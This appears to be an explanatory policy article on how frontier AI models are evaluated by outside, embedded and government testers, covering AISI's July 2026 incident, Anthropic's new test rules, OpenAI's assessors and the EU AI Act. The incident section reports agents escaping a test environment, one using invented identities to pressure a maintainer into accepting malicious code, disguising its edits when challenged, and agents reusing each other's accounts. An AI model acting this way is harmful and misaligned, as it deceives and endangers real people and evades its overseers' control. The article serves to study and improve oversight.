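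Outside reviewers can't read everything themselves. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

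### When the test itself does harm

Testers who switch off a model's safeguards to measure its skill also remove some of the protections that would stop it from harming people. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that agents under test had spent up to three days acting without authorisation against real people and organisations.

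AISI compared two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. It deliberately turned off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts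 it left behind.

The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but said harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that AISI called the Mythos sequence its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

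Agents misbehaved in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 runs with Sol. These aren't reliable estimates of how often the models misbehave, because some agents built on what others had left behind, and a mistake in the instructions for some runs made it look as if the task could only be solved by breaking the rules. The mistake is only part of the explanation, because agents also broke out of the exercise in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it as intended.

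AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, and it was not monitoring the runs in real time. It admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alarm. According to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, AISI disabled access to the tested models for all its users later that day and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre. It also planned to have an outside organisation, METR, review the incident.

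Anthropic responded to this incident and its own by temporarily stopping outside cyber evaluations of models it had not yet released. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it paused its in-house tests briefly too. By the end of August outside tests had resumed under new rules, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out for anyone testing unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

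- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the tester confirms this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape from the environment under close supervision, so that the tester can find weaknesses.
- The tester checks that the task can be solved.
- The instructions say what the model may and may not do, and do not simply claim that it has no internet access.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes out of bounds.

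These rules would probably have prevented much of what happened in July. AISI's later simulations with GPT-6 Astra support the rule on instructions, since unauthorised attacks almost stopped when the instructions ruled out internet access. But cutting off the internet may make a model look less capable than it is, because real attackers look things up and download tools. AISI is building finer network controls that should let agents reach only what they need.

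The halt also showed how much outside testing depends on the developer's consent. Anthropic had good reason to stop the tests for a few weeks, but a company could also stop them because it disliked the results. The halt came shortly before Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. A testing agreement would protect outsiders better if it required the developer to delay the release whenever outside tests are paused.

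### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can see applications, logs and configuration records that outside tests would not reveal. Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised on 12 September to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same.

Six days later Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's work includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards, with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

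Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with AI developers and to accept no payment that depends on their findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

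Accenture appears to fail the first of these conditions. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group to sell Claude to large organisations, and Accenture was to train about 30,000 of its staff on it, according to Anthropic (2025). An embarrassing report on Claude's safeguards could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, but the law and professional bodies set rules on those auditors' conflicts of interest and can punish a dishonest audit. The evaluator deal is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, and Anthropic promised to add other evaluators.

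METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, may be one of the outside evaluators. In September it was in talks to do part of the embedded evaluation at its own expense. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has also agreed to investigate the four incidents at Anthropic. That agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. Employees are allowed to share confidential information with the investigators.

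OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each assessor will do.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
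| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These questions are mostly about what models do on their own. None of the four assignments, as described, is to jailbreak the public model's cyber or biology filters or to measure how many abusive accounts OpenAI misses. Even if all the assessors reported good results, outsiders would know little more about whether a criminal can get an exploit from Astra.

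Their access is also limited. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, points out that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on security, technical or intellectual property grounds and choose which employees Apollo speaks to. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. METR's work is narrower than the method it proposed in October, which called for access close to that of an employee studying similar questions.

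In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Its terms do allow Apollo to publicly explain the conditions it worked under, which makes the limits easier to judge. If OpenAI refuses to show it something important, Apollo can tell readers that its conclusions have a gap.

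### Voluntary promises and binding powers

Governments have so far obtained most of their access by agreement. The American process under the executive order of 2 June is voluntary, although ten days later the Commerce Department resorted to compulsion over Fable 5 by using export controls. When the department lifted the controls, Anthropic promised government testers early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so officials can test both before a broad release.

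Anthropic also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them, and provide staff and computing for government tests. It did not promise to publish the results, and it included none when it reported that CAISI had approved Fable 5's safeguards.

The Center for AI Safety cites a Financial Times report that CAISI and the National Security Agency would play a crucial role in setting and monitoring standards for new models. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request but said it did not want that kind of process to become the long-term default. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

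In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, companies also promised that each would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. OpenAI counts its four assessors towards the accord's independent assessments. An auditor of internal controls mainly checks whether a company followed its own procedures, and a company can follow them perfectly and still have a filter that an expert breaks in six hours.

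State law can make audits compulsory. Illinois has an audit law, and California legislators have proposed bills on auditors. An auditor who only has to compare a company's conduct with its published safety policy can do so without attempting a jailbreak. To cover safeguards, the law would have to require adversarial testing by skilled people and give them the right to test the live system. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor will also be tempted to replace a strict one with a lenient one.

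California has also sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general says the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can order a company to hand over records that it would not voluntarily show an outside assessor, but a lawsuit comes after the harm and may take years.

The European Union has the most direct binding powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model through an API or its source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide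 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Arrangement | Does it test misuse safeguards? | Is it binding? | Who pays the checker? | What becomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commitments to CAISI and other US agencies | Yes, before broad release | No | The US government, with staff and computing from Anthropic | No promise to publish results |
| AISI's work with developers | Yes | No | The British government | Some articles by AISI, and summaries in developers' system cards |
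| Accenture at Anthropic | Yes | Only as a contract | Anthropic | No reporting standard yet |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Mainly alignment and internal monitoring | Only as contracts | METR takes no money from AI companies | Public reports, under terms agreed with OpenAI |
| The EU's AI Act | It can, if the Commission orders an evaluation | Yes | The Commission, for its own evaluations | No general duty to publish the Commission's findings |

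The Commission can compel a developer to open its systems, but it still needs people who can break the safeguards. AISI has such people but can't compel developers to give them access. In a joint test, the Commission could order the access and experts like AISI's could try to break the safeguards. The testers could safely publish how many hours they spent, which version they attacked, what access they had and whether they succeeded, but not the jailbreak itself, because that would help attackers.
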